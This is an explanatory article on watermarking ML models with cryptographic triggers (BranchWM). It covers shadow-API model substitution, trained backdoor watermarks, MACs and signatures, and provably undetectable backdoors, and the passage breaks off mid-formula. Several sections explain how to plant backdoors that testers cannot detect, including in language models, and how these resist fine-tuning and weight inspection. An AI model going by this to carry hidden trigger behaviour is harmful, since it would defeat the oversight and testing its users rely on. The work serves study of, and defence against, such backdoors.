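# Model watermarking with cryptographically hidden triggers and provably unchanged performance

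## Background: proving that a service runs your model

Model watermarking marks a machine-learning model so that its owner can recognise it later, even when somebody else runs it or sells access to it. Most techniques train the model to respond to a few secret inputs with answers that no unmarked model would give, and the owner can use those inputs as a test. This training changes the model, so it may also change the answers that paying customers receive.

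*Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed BranchWM, a design that leaves the model untouched. The owner adds a second code path, the branch, to the service customers use to reach the model. The branch checks each query for a code that only the owner's secret key can produce. If it finds one, the service replies with a statement of ownership; otherwise it returns the model's answer unchanged. The claim that ordinary customers lose nothing rests on the cryptography, which gives anyone without the key no realistic chance of producing such a code, by accident or on purpose.

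### Three parties and two frauds

Zhao and colleagues consider a market with three parties. A model owner spends heavily to build a model and sells access to it through an API (application programming interface), a network address that takes queries and returns answers. An application provider buys that access and builds a product on it, such as a chatbot, without needing machine learning expertise. End users pay for the product. They see the provider's website and whatever name the provider gives the model, and they don't deal with the owner.

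The provider can cheat in two ways. In substitution, it advertises the famous model A but answers from a cheap model B. Users pay for quality they do not get, the provider keeps the difference in price, and A's reputation suffers for B's mistakes. In relabelling, the provider sends the queries to A but tells users that the answers come from its own model. A's owner still collects its fees but loses the credit and perhaps the customers. Zhao and colleagues do not consider cheating by someone inside the owner's company.

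Either way, the owner has only black-box access to the suspect product. The owner can send queries and read answers like any other user, but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the code that routes each query.

### How common the fraud is

The best evidence on substitution comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of "shadow APIs". These services resell proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Gemini under the seller's own credentials, bypass the official provider's regional blocks, and do not document where they send queries. To find them, the researchers started with papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used a language-model API, and 21 of those sent queries to a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the same addresses, added any new ones they found, and repeated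 the search until no more appeared. They identified 17 services, which 187 research papers had used. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

The team chose three services for close testing, labelled A, E and H, because they were popular, were open to the public and offered the main model families. It tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. Each endpoint got the same prompts and settings as the official API, and the team averaged the results of three runs.

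On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%, while the versions sold under that name by all three services scored about 37%. On a legal reasoning test, the services' versions scored 40 to 43 percentage points below the official model. Service A's Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points below the official version on competition mathematics. But service E stayed within 2.64 points of the official APIs on average across the mathematics and science tests.

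Zhang and colleagues also checked which model gave the answers, because a bad score alone does not show that the model was swapped. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of probing questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. When they tested LLMmap on six of their own endpoints, where they knew which model was running, it raised a false alarm in 3% of cases and missed a substitution in 5%. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one mismatch, so false alarms alone do not explain the 11 they found.

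The eleven cases differ, however. Four matched a small open model from a different developer: GPT-5 at services A and E looked like GLM-4-9B, GPT-4o-mini at H looked like Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepSeek-Chat at H looked like Gemma-2-9B. Service A charged the full official price for its GPT-5, and H charged 9% above the official price for its GPT-4o-mini. Two more were sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model but matched the non-reasoning version. The remaining five matched a close relative of the advertised model. In four of these, the relative was newer or larger than the advertised model, which would be an odd substitution for a service trying to cheat.

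Two results are also hard to reconcile with the identity check. The GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B lost only 2 to 8 points on competition mathematics, much less than expected if a nine-billion-parameter model had replaced GPT-5, so the match may be wrong. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the check at all three services but lost about 47 points on the medical questions. Zhang and colleagues guess that the services ran the genuine model but cut its reasoning budget to save money. They caution that a match supports a suspicion but does not prove which model is running. Their measurements cover three services between September and December 2025, which is enough to show that buyers often do not get what was advertised, but too little to accuse any one seller.

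Relabelling is harder to document, and the audit did not look for it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), describes a related case from 2024. A team released Llama3-V without properly crediting the model it was derived from, another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and withdrew it after public scrutiny. That team reused openly released weights rather than reselling API access, so the case provides little evidence of how often application providers relabel.

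### What a checker needs to see

LLMmap relies on behavioral traits that a model already has. Researchers often call such traits fingerprints, though some also use the word for marks that an owner plants. A watermark is always planted, so the owner, unlike an outside auditor, can choose a reaction so unlikely that the test doesn't depend on how closely models resemble each other.

Watermarks fall into three kinds, depending on what the checker must be able to see. A white-box watermark sits in the model's internals, such as in the statistics of its weights, and the checker has to open the model to read it. This is of little use against an application provider, who will not volunteer its files and, if it is relabelling, does not have them. A black-box watermark appears in the model's answers to queries that the checker chooses. With an output-only watermark (Zhao and colleagues write "no-box"),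 the checker can read it from answers to questions that somebody else asked. One well-known output-only scheme sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words, and later counts them.

Output-only watermarks need answers long enough to carry a signal, which rules out a classifier that returns a single label. They also bias the model's choice of words in the text that every customer receives. A black-box watermark is the natural choice for an owner who can query the suspect product, and before BranchWM nearly all such watermarks were trained into the model.

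### How a trained watermark works

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern that most later black-box schemes follow. Security researchers already knew about backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and triggers with special inputs. The paper used the same technique to benefit the model's owner. Its procedure, tested on image classifiers, has three stages.

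The owner first assembles a trigger set. Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract images unrelated to the classifier's task and assigned each a random class. One swirl of colour, for example, was labelled "automobile". The labels are deliberately wrong, so skill at recognising cars would not lead a network to that answer, and a network that gives it was almost certainly trained on the pair. Because each label is drawn independently, someone who learns a few of the pairs learns nothing about the rest.

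The owner then trains the network, an 18-layer design called ResNet-18, on ordinary photographs in batches of 100 or more, adding two trigger images to every batch. In tests, two worked better than four or eight. The owner can add the trigger images from the start of training or while continuing to train a finished model. Watermarks added from the start proved harder to remove.

To verify a suspect service, the owner sends it the trigger images and counts how many come back with the secret labels. Marked networks returned the secret label for all 100 images. Unmarked ones did so for 7 of 100 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 1 of 100 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), roughly what blind guessing would score. An unrelated ten-class network that guessed blindly would match all 100 labels with probability $10^{-100}$.

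An owner could make up the trigger set after seeing the suspect model's answers, so Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, which fixes the set without revealing it. Each set can serve as proof only once, because a cheat can retrain the model to answer the images differently after they are public. The owner can train in several sets and reveal one per dispute, but Adi and colleagues warn that a model can hold only a limited number before its accuracy suffers. An advantage of the method is that the mark is stored in the weights, so copying the file also copies the mark, although it often fades when a thief trains a fresh model on the marked model's answers.

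### Why training gives no guarantee

Write $\theta$ for all the weights together, $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's answer to input $x$, and $\ell$ for a measure of error. Training on ordinary examples $(x, y)$ and trigger examples $(t, y_t)$ looks for weights that make a single total small:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_{(t,y_t)} \ell\big(f_\theta(t), y_t\big).$$

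Both sums depend on the same $\theta$, so training the network to label a swirl of colour as an automobile also changes weights that it uses to classify real photographs. The ordinary examples can counteract this, but only for photographs in the training set. The formula doesn't limit how much the marked network's answers may differ from the unmarked network's on inputs that customers send later. Nobody can determine that difference by inspecting the weights either, so the owner has to test on a sample and hope that it is representative.

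Adi and colleagues prove a theorem that covers preserved accuracy, among other properties. The theorem assumes a backdooring algorithm, which they define as a procedure whose output errs on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs outside the trigger set. Preserved accuracy follows from this definition in a couple of lines, but whether real training satisfies the definition has to be tested experimentally.

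The property is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only average accuracy. Two classifiers can both be right 93% of the time and be wrong about different photographs, so a customer whose product depended on particular answers could notice the switch. Xu and colleagues use the same standard in their survey. They list "harmlessness" among the requirements for a good mark and say that marking should not significantly impair performance.

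The watermark could plausibly do little damage, because large networks have more weights than their main task requires and the watermark may settle in a part that the task hardly uses. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mapped the activity inside a network with the abstract-image watermark and found that trigger images and ordinary photographs activated separate regions. This finding supports the explanation but does not measure the damage.

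Networks also generalise, and so does a trained watermark. In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to trigger patterns and found that the noisy versions still set off the watermark. Attackers exploit this by searching for an approximate trigger and then training the model to forget it. In ordinary use, it means that more inputs produce the secret answer than the owner chose, and the owner has no list of them. Qiu and colleagues trained a network to ignore near misses, which reduced the noise it tolerated about tenfold, from a standard deviation of 0.357 to 0.036 on CIFAR-10, but did not eliminate that tolerance.

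### What trained watermarks cost in practice

Later papers use the 2018 method as a baseline, so several groups have independently measured its effect on accuracy. The table compares the original figures with those reported in DeepTracer, SEW and a third recent paper, *ComMark* by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025). Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly.

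| Measured by | Dataset and network | Unmarked | Marked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.42 | 93.81 | +0.39 |
| | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.01 | 73.67 | −0.34 |
| | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.64 | 66.51 | −0.13 |
| Yang and colleagues (DeepTracer) | CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 85.10 | 84.66 | −0.44 |
| | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 51.51 | 48.29 | −3.22 |
| Yang and colleagues (ComMark) | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 95.59 | 93.23 | −2.36 |
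| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.79 | 88.53 | −1.26 |
| | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 66.09 | 65.19 | −0.90 |
| Qiu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.16 | 92.51 | −0.65 |
| | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.87 | 75.70 | −0.17 |
| | Tiny ImageNet, EfficientNet-B3 | 53.90 | 53.51 | −0.39 |

Ten of the eleven comparisons show a loss of accuracy, and seven of those losses are under one point. The DeepTracer experiments include ten unmarked CIFAR-100 networks of the same architecture, and their accuracy ranges from 51.51% to 52.08%, so a difference of half a point may be due to chance in training. The larger losses are harder to attribute to chance, but their size varies between laboratories. The same method, on the same type of network and the same dataset, lowered accuracy by 0.17 points in one laboratory and 3.22 in another, where the networks were much less accurate to begin with.

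Newer watermarks can still reduce accuracy. DeepTracer's own watermark gained 0.28 points on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.95 on CIFAR-100, while ComMark's lost 1.67 and 1.03. Margin-based watermarks, which push the trigger examples far from the boundary between classes, had the worst results. In the DeepTracer tests, one of these lost 10.39 points on CIFAR-100 but gained 3.65 on CIFAR-10. Qiu and colleagues found that a margin-based watermark reduced a network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 53.90% to 19.39%. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method carefully, so these figures may favor the newer designs. An owner would also notice a drop that large and not release the model, but has no way to know how much accuracy the watermark will take away before paying for the training run.

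Watermarking a language model often changes its accuracy very little. In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) marked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and averaged its accuracy over 18 standard tasks. The unmarked model scored 0.640. After marking with two established methods, which teach the model fixed replies to secret prompts, it scored 0.636 and 0.645. ForgetMark instead trains the model to lose 100 answers that it used to give with confidence, and the owner later checks that they are missing. The model marked this way scored 0.631.

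The number of secret prompts affects performance more than the method does. The two established schemes used only 8 and 10 prompts. When Xu and colleagues varied the number in their own scheme, the average score stayed at 0.640 with 25 prompts but fell to 0.593 with 200, a drop that customers might well notice. A better technique may raise this limit. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports as many as 24,576 trained prompts without a significant drop in performance, whereas an older scheme that paired English prompts with random replies deteriorated after 256. The improvement came from choosing replies that harm the model less, though they are also somewhat less unusual.

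A competent team that trains a modest watermark into a language model will usually lose very little accuracy on average, and may not be able to measure the loss at all, so owners don't need a proof of unchanged performance to avoid a heavy loss. A proof would still be useful because it would cover each answer rather than only the averages that benchmarks measure, and it would hold for every new version of the model without new tests. The owner could also make as many triggers as it liked without changing the weights. These advantages matter most to customers who cannot tolerate an unexplained change in any answer.

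### Hashes, tags and signatures

The proof uses tools from cryptography. The simplest is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The standard hash function SHA-512, for example, returns 512 bits whether the input is a single word or a whole film. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one letter of the input gives an unrelated output. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. People use hashes to check that a download has arrived intact. However, computing a hash needs no secret, so anyone who has the function can do it, and a correct hash doesn't show who computed it.

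A message authentication code, or MAC, takes a message $M$ and a secret key $k$ and returns a short tag, $\mathrm{tag} = \mathrm{Mac}_k(M)$. To check a message, somebody who holds the same key recomputes the tag and compares it with the one received. Banks and websites use MACs to check that nobody has altered a message on the way.

In a toy version, the key is the pair of numbers 37 and 52, and the message is a number. The owner makes a tag by multiplying the message by 37, adding 52, and taking the remainder after division by 101. For the message 20, this gives $37 \times 20 + 52 = 792$, which leaves remainder 85, so the owner sends "20, tag 85". The receiver, who also knows the key, repeats the calculation, gets 85, and accepts the message. If an attacker changes the message to 22 but not the tag, the receiver computes $37 \times 22 + 52 = 866$, gets remainder 58, and rejects the message.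 An attacker who doesn't have the key and guesses a tag for a new message has a one in 101 chance of being right.

The toy scheme fails once the cheat has seen two honest tags. From "20, tag 85" and "22, tag 58", anyone can use school algebra to work out 37 and 52, and then forge a tag for any message. A serious MAC must resist much stronger attacks, and cryptographers describe this requirement as a game. The attacker chooses messages $M_1, \dots, M_q$, one after another, and receives the correct tag for each. It wins if it can then produce a valid tag for a message that is not on the list. A MAC is existentially unforgeable under chosen message attack if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time wins with more than a negligible probability. The BranchWM proof relies on this property.

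"Negligible" is defined in terms of a security parameter, $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the system and is often the key length in bits. A probability is negligible if, as $\lambda$ grows, it eventually drops below the inverse of every polynomial in $\lambda$, such as $1/\lambda^{2}$ or $1/\lambda^{100}$. The chance of guessing a random key in one attempt, $2^{-\lambda}$, is negligible because each extra bit halves it, but a chance of $1/\lambda^{3}$ is not. With a 128-bit key, an attacker who had tried a billion keys a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in a trillion of finding the right one. The definition describes what happens as keys get longer and doesn't guarantee security at any particular length, so engineers still have to choose a $\lambda$ that is large enough.

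A digital signature serves a similar purpose but uses two keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign. An attacker who obtains a program that verifies signatures therefore can't use it to forge one, whereas a program that verifies MAC tags must contain the key that creates them.

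## The original idea: a signature check beside a classifier

BranchWM's branch began as an attack described in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which examines what a dishonest trainer could hide in a model it builds for someone else. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the classifier on past applications it had held back, and it is as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has also built in a way to control the decision, and it sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. The applicant changes a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and the classifier approves the loan. The bank's tests miss this because ordinary applications don't contain the right digits.

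Formally, a backdoor is a pair of procedures. The first produces a classifier and a secret key. The second, Activate, uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$, the trigger, for which the classifier gives the answer the key holder wants.

### The checksum version

The simplest construction uses no cryptography. It starts from a finished network $N$ that reads $d$ numbers and answers yes or no. The trainer divides the $d$ positions into $n$ groups, $I_1, \dots, I_n$, and draws a secret string of $n$ random bits, $v$. For each group, the branch counts the numbers that are not negative and records the parity of the count: 1 if it is odd, 0 if it is even. The check passes only if all $n$ parities match $v$:

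$$c(x) = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \bigoplus_{j \in I_i} \mathrm{sgn}(x_j) = v_i \Big).$$

Here $\mathrm{sgn}(x_j)$ is 1 if $x_j$ is non-negative and 0 if it is negative, $\bigoplus$ gives the parity, and $\bigwedge$ means that every condition must hold. A selector after the network and the check outputs $N(x)$ if the check fails. If the check passes, the selector instead outputs the sign of one input number, whose position the trainer chose in advance, so the trigger also sets the output.

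Suppose an application consists of nine numbers in three groups ($n = 3$) and the secret string is 1, 0, 1. The sign of the ninth number gives the answer, with plus meaning "approve". The applicant's ninth number is negative. Snoogle first makes it positive, then repairs each group's parity by flipping one other sign.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signs | + + − | + − − | − + − |
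| Original parity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret string | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Signs in the trigger | + + + | − − − | + + + |
| Parity in the trigger | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Four signs have changed, and a trigger never needs more than $n + 1$ such changes. The sizes of the numbers stay the same.

For any given application, a random secret string matches the three parities with probability $1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/8$. With $n$ groups, the probability of a false trigger is $2^{-n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an $n$ of about 2048, which makes this probability less than $10^{-616}$.

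This probability is over the random choice of $v$, not over the applications. Once the trainer has fixed $v$, each application either passes the check or doesn't. If 60% of applicants had the parities 1, 0, 1, the toy branch above would treat that 60% wrongly. Averaged over all eight possible strings, the affected share is still 1/8. For large $n$, this average is so small that the trainer is very unlikely to draw a $v$ that affects a noticeable share of inputs. With $n = 2048$, the chance that more than a $2^{-1024}$ share of inputs pass is at most $2^{-1024}$.

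Querying does not help a suspicious bank either, since each failed query rules out only one of the $2^n$ possible strings. But the construction has two faults. Anyone who opens the network can see the parity gates and the selector, and can read $v$ from them. Anyone who has three triggers can also make a fourth, without knowing $v$, by writing a plus wherever an odd number of the three have a plus. Each group's parity is then $v_i + v_i + v_i$, which is odd exactly when $v_i$ is 1, so the new input passes the check.

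### The signature version

A digital signature removes the second fault. The trainer generates a private signing key $sk$, which it keeps, and a public verification key $vk$, which goes into the model. The model reads its input as a string of bits in three parts, $x = (w, y, s)$. Most of the input is $w$, a single bit $y$ holds the desired answer, and the last $n$ bits, $s$, are a possible signature. If $h$ is the original classifier, with answers $+1$ and $-1$, the backdoored classifier is

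$$\tilde h(w, y, s) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y) \text{ under } vk,\\ h(w, y, s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The last bits of an ordinary application are the low-order digits of some figures and don't form a valid signature, so $h$ runs on the whole input as usual. To make a trigger, Snoogle leaves $w$ alone, sets $y$, signs the pair $(w, y)$ with $sk$, and writes the signature over the last $n$ bits. Because the signature covers both $w$ and $y$, an applicant who buys one trigger cannot move its signature to another application or use it to reverse the answer.

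The scheme must be strongly unforgeable. The forgery game is the same as for a MAC, except that the attacker also receives $vk$ and can win with a new signature on a message it has already seen signed. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do, which is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

The signature check can also be built into the network, since layers of threshold units can carry out any fixed logical calculation. A long calculation would normally need many layers, but Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by having the signer include every intermediate step of the verification in the signature. The network then only has to confirm each step separately and combine the results. With one family of signature schemes, four layers are enough, so the check adds no depth to a network that already has at least four.

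### What "undetectable" means

Undetectability compares $\tilde h$ with the classifier $h$ that honest training would have produced. A tester $A$ examines one of the two, without knowing which, and outputs 0 or 1 as its guess. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every tester that can only send queries, and has a realistic amount of computing time, satisfies

$$\Big| \Pr\big[A^{\tilde h} = 1\big] - \Pr\big[A^{h} = 1\big] \Big| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

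The superscript shows which classifier answers the queries, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is a negligible function of the security parameter. White-box undetectability requires the same condition to hold for testers that receive a complete description of the model, including every weight. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, this is strictly stronger, because such a tester can run any query and also inspect the internals. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker notion, in which the tester sees only averages such as the expected error. The benchmark comparisons that support trained watermarks are evidence for this weaker notion.

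Non-replicability concerns people who have already seen triggers. The attacker holds $\tilde h$ and may submit inputs of its choice to Activate, which returns a trigger for each. It wins if it can then produce two inputs, $x^*$ and $\tilde x^*$, that lie close together but get different answers, where $\tilde x^*$ is not one of the triggers it received. A flat rule that no attacker may win would be impossible to satisfy, because many classifiers have adversarial examples, small changes of input that flip the answer without any backdoor. The definition therefore compares this "real" attacker with an "ideal" one that holds $\tilde h$ but never sees a trigger. For every real attacker there must be an ideal attacker such that

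$$\Pr[A_{\text{real}} \text{ wins}] - \Pr[A_{\text{ideal}} \text{ wins}] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Read literally, the definition has a loophole. It bars received triggers only from the second position, so an attacker could ask for the trigger of $x_1$ and then submit the pair with the trigger first and $x_1$ second. The proof requires barring received triggers from both positions, which closes the loophole.

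### Why the guarantees follow from unforgeability

The two classifiers disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Until a tester sends one, the answers it gets from $\tilde h$ are exactly those it would get from $h$. Its advantage therefore cannot exceed its chance of ever sending one:

$$\Big| \Pr\big[A^{\tilde h} = 1\big] - \Pr\big[A^{h} = 1\big] \Big| \le \Pr[A \text{ sends a validly signed input}].$$

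Suppose some tester managed this 1% of the time. A forger could run that tester, answer its queries with $\tilde h$, check each query with the public key, and output the first valid signature. The forger would then succeed 1% of the time without having seen any signatures, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme. So the right-hand side is negligible, and the backdoor is black-box undetectable.

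The forger in this argument has $vk$, so the argument applies even if the tester has read all the code of $\tilde h$. The tester can then see the signature check, and so knows about the backdoor, but still cannot find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagree.

Undetectability also implies that the two classifiers have the same generalization error, the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh example, up to a negligible difference. If the errors differed noticeably, a tester could tell the classifiers apart by trying them on enough labelled examples. For the signature version there is a direct bound:

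$$\big| \mathrm{err}(\tilde h) - \mathrm{err}(h) \big| \le \Pr_{X}[X \text{ contains a valid signature}],$$

where $X$ is a random application. If the right-hand side were more than negligible, collecting loan applications would be a way to forge signatures. Adi and colleagues had to assume that their training procedure did little harm outside the trigger set. Here the corresponding statement follows from the security of the signature, whatever the classifier and whatever its task.

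Non-replicability also relies on the strong unforgeability of the signature scheme. Suppose a real attacker wins with some pair of inputs. If either input contained a valid signature, the attacker would have produced a message-signature pair it never received, which strong unforgeability rules out except with negligible probability. The winning pair must therefore be an adversarial example of the original classifier $h$, unrelated to the backdoor. Ordinary unforgeability would not be enough, because the attacker might keep the message from an old trigger and change only the signature.

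An ideal attacker can find the same kind of pair by swapping the keys:

1. It generates a key pair of its own, $(vk', sk')$.
2. It replaces $vk$ with $vk'$ in its copy of $\tilde h$.
3. It runs the real attacker on the altered model and, whenever that attacker asks for a trigger, signs one with $sk'$.
4. It outputs whatever pair the real attacker produces.

The real attacker cannot detect the swap, since both key pairs come from the same generator, so it wins as often as before. Neither input in its pair has a valid signature under $vk'$, for the reason just given, or under $vk$, since that would also be a forgery. Both models therefore return $h$'s output on both inputs, and a pair that wins against the altered model also wins against the original. The real attacker thus gained nothing from seeing genuine triggers that the ideal attacker could not produce itself. The property covers only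 new triggers, so anyone who has intercepted an old one can still reuse it.

### Hiding the branch from someone who reads the weights

The signature version is not white-box undetectable, because someone who reads the network carefully may find the verification circuit. To achieve white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues used random Fourier features, where a network's single hidden layer consists of cosines with random weights and only the output layer is trained. The dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret vector $k$. Adding $k$ to any input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the network's answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. But anyone who sees both an input and its triggered version can subtract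 one from the other to recover $k$, then use it on every other input.

In 2022, it was an open question whether one backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) presents one for networks that the trainer obfuscates before release, scrambling the code so that reading it is little more useful than querying it. The honest model must be obfuscated the same way, and the only known methods with the required guarantee are far too slow for practical use. The paper leaves open whether its version for language models is non-replicable.

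*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs no obfuscation, but the network must begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input. The backdoor makes two distant inputs produce almost the same output, and even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of detecting it. The paper also reports that, in the Fourier construction of 2022, an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

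| Construction | Models it covers | Hidden from a reader of the weights | New triggers from old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature | Any | No | Infeasible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosines | Yes | Easy |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated classifiers | Yes | Infeasible |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Fixed random first layer, limits on later layers | Yes | Easy |

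Only the signature version works with any model and is cheap enough to run.

### Further training

A bank that can't find a backdoor might try to remove it by training the model a little more. Gradient training adjusts each weight in proportion to a derivative, which measures how much a tiny change in that weight would affect the error. A weight whose derivative is zero therefore stays the same.

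The weights in the signature check usually have zero derivatives. The bank cannot sign anything, so its training examples contain no triggers and the check fails on all of them. Suppose the last unit of a small check takes three partial results, each 0 or 1, and outputs $\max(0,\, a_1 + a_2 + a_3 - 2.5)$. If two of them are 1, the sum inside is $-0.5$ and the output is 0. A small change to a weight might move the sum to $-0.49$, but the output is still 0, so the error does not change and training does not update the weight. The classifier beside the check still trains normally.

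Goldwasser and colleagues give this as an intuition about most natural versions of the branch. The theorem they prove is more general. They show that any network $N$ can become a network $N'$ that computes the same function, is only a constant factor larger and one layer deeper, and does not change at all under gradient descent. The construction places three copies of $N$ side by side and adds a unit that takes a majority vote, which outputs 1 when

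$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 \ge \tfrac{3}{2},$$

where $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the copies' outputs, each 0 or 1. Changing any one weight inside a copy can alter at most that copy's vote, and the other two still decide the result. The voting unit has slack as well: since the copies always agree, its threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 3. Every derivative is therefore zero, on every input.

The theorem covers less than the word "persistence" suggests. It depends on changing one weight at a time, so it gives no protection against pruning or random noise added to all the weights at once, which can damage two copies together. It also assumes that the error depends on the weights only through the network's answers. Weight decay, a common training option, breaks this assumption by adding a penalty for large weights, which has its own derivative. Persistence also prevents the network from learning,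 so a bank that tried to fine-tune $N'$ on new loans would see no improvement and have good reason to become suspicious. The informal argument about the signature check is more useful in practice because it still applies when the rest of the model improves.

Altering the inputs is a more promising defence. The 2022 paper analyses smoothing, in which the bank runs the model on many noisy copies of each application and averages the answers. The noise corrupts the signature, so a trigger that differs only slightly from an ordinary input gets nearly the same answer as that input. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design triggers that still work. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers have enough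 mathematical structure.

### From a threat to a mark

The 2022 paper concludes that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept that it may contain a backdoor. It mentions watermarking only in passing, when it discusses the work of Adi and colleagues. But the trainer may also be the model's rightful owner, who wants to recognise its own product. In that case, the same branch can serve as a watermark. The owner keeps the signing key, and the selector returns evidence of ownership instead of a loan approval. The impossibility of finding an input on which the two models differ is alarming for the bank, but it assures the owner's customers that the mark will not affect them.

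Several groups have turned such backdoors into watermarks. Zhao and colleagues created BranchWM by combining the signature branch with Adi and colleagues' idea of using backdoors as watermarks. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built both an attack and a watermark from a classifier with a signature verifier running in parallel. They prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier's weights, but the proof assumes that nobody tampers with the verifier. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using their backdoor to prove who trained a model. The owner reveals the secret vector, and anyone can confirm with two queries that the model maps it and the zero vector to unusually similar outputs.

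The new purpose changes the design's requirements. Snoogle's trigger had to resemble a particular customer's application, but an owner can start from any query. Snoogle also had to deliver the model to the bank, so the verification key had to be safe to reveal. An owner who sells only API access keeps the code on its own servers, where the application provider cannot look for or delete the branch. Black-box undetectability is then enough, and the check can use a secret key. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the signature with a MAC, which is faster to verify.

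## The watermark protocol: making, detecting and answering a trigger

Because BranchWM relies on a MAC, the owner needs its secret key to make triggers and the running service needs the same key to recognise them. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide the design into two modules. The inner module is code inside the service that detects triggers and generates evidence of ownership. The outer module generates triggers and checks that evidence. The owner keeps the outer module private or opens it only to a trusted third party, such as an arbitrator in a dispute, who can then make triggers too.

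### The procedures and where they run

| Procedure | Who runs it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyGen | Owner, once | Security parameter $\lambda$ | Secret key $k$ |
| Deploy | Owner, once | Service, watermarking code, ownership information $c$, key $k$ | Marked service |
| TriggerGen | Owner or trusted third party | Ordinary query $x$, key $k$ | Trigger $x_{\mathrm{tri}}$ |
| Detect | Service, on every query | Query, key $k$ | 1 for a trigger, 0 otherwise |
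| Prove | Service, when Detect returns 1 | Model's answer, $c$, $k$ | Answer that carries $c$ |
| Verify | Owner or trusted third party | Trigger, answer, $c$, $k$ | Valid or invalid |

Deploy adds the branch to a finished service. It does not take the model's weights as input, so the procedure is the same for a language model and an image classifier. The ownership information $c$ is whatever the owner wants the evidence to contain, such as the names of the company and the model.

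When a query arrives, the marked service passes it to the model and to Detect at the same time. Normally Detect returns 0, and the service is in what Zhao and colleagues call the service state. When Detect returns 1, the service enters the forensic state, and Prove writes the ownership information into the model's answer. An unmarked service is always in the service state. In practice the state has to be set for each query rather than for the whole server, because a busy service answers many customers at once and the owner's test should not affect them.

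To investigate a suspect product, the owner sends it a trigger and runs Verify on the reply. If the provider is relabelling model A, the product forwards the trigger to A's service and the reply contains A's evidence. If the provider has substituted a cheaper model, the trigger never reaches A's branch, so the reply doesn't contain that evidence.

Zhao and colleagues group Detect and Prove under the name Branch, which they define in two incompatible ways. In the first definition, Branch takes the suspect service and a trigger as inputs and returns the trigger with its answer, which describes the owner sending a test query from outside. In the second, Branch consists of Detect and Prove, the code that runs inside the service. Implementers need the second definition.

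### Three conditions for correctness

Write $S_k$ for a service marked with key $k$, $S$ for the same service without a watermark, and $S_{k'}$ for a service marked with some other random key $k'$. For a trigger made with $k$, Zhao and colleagues require:

$$\begin{aligned}
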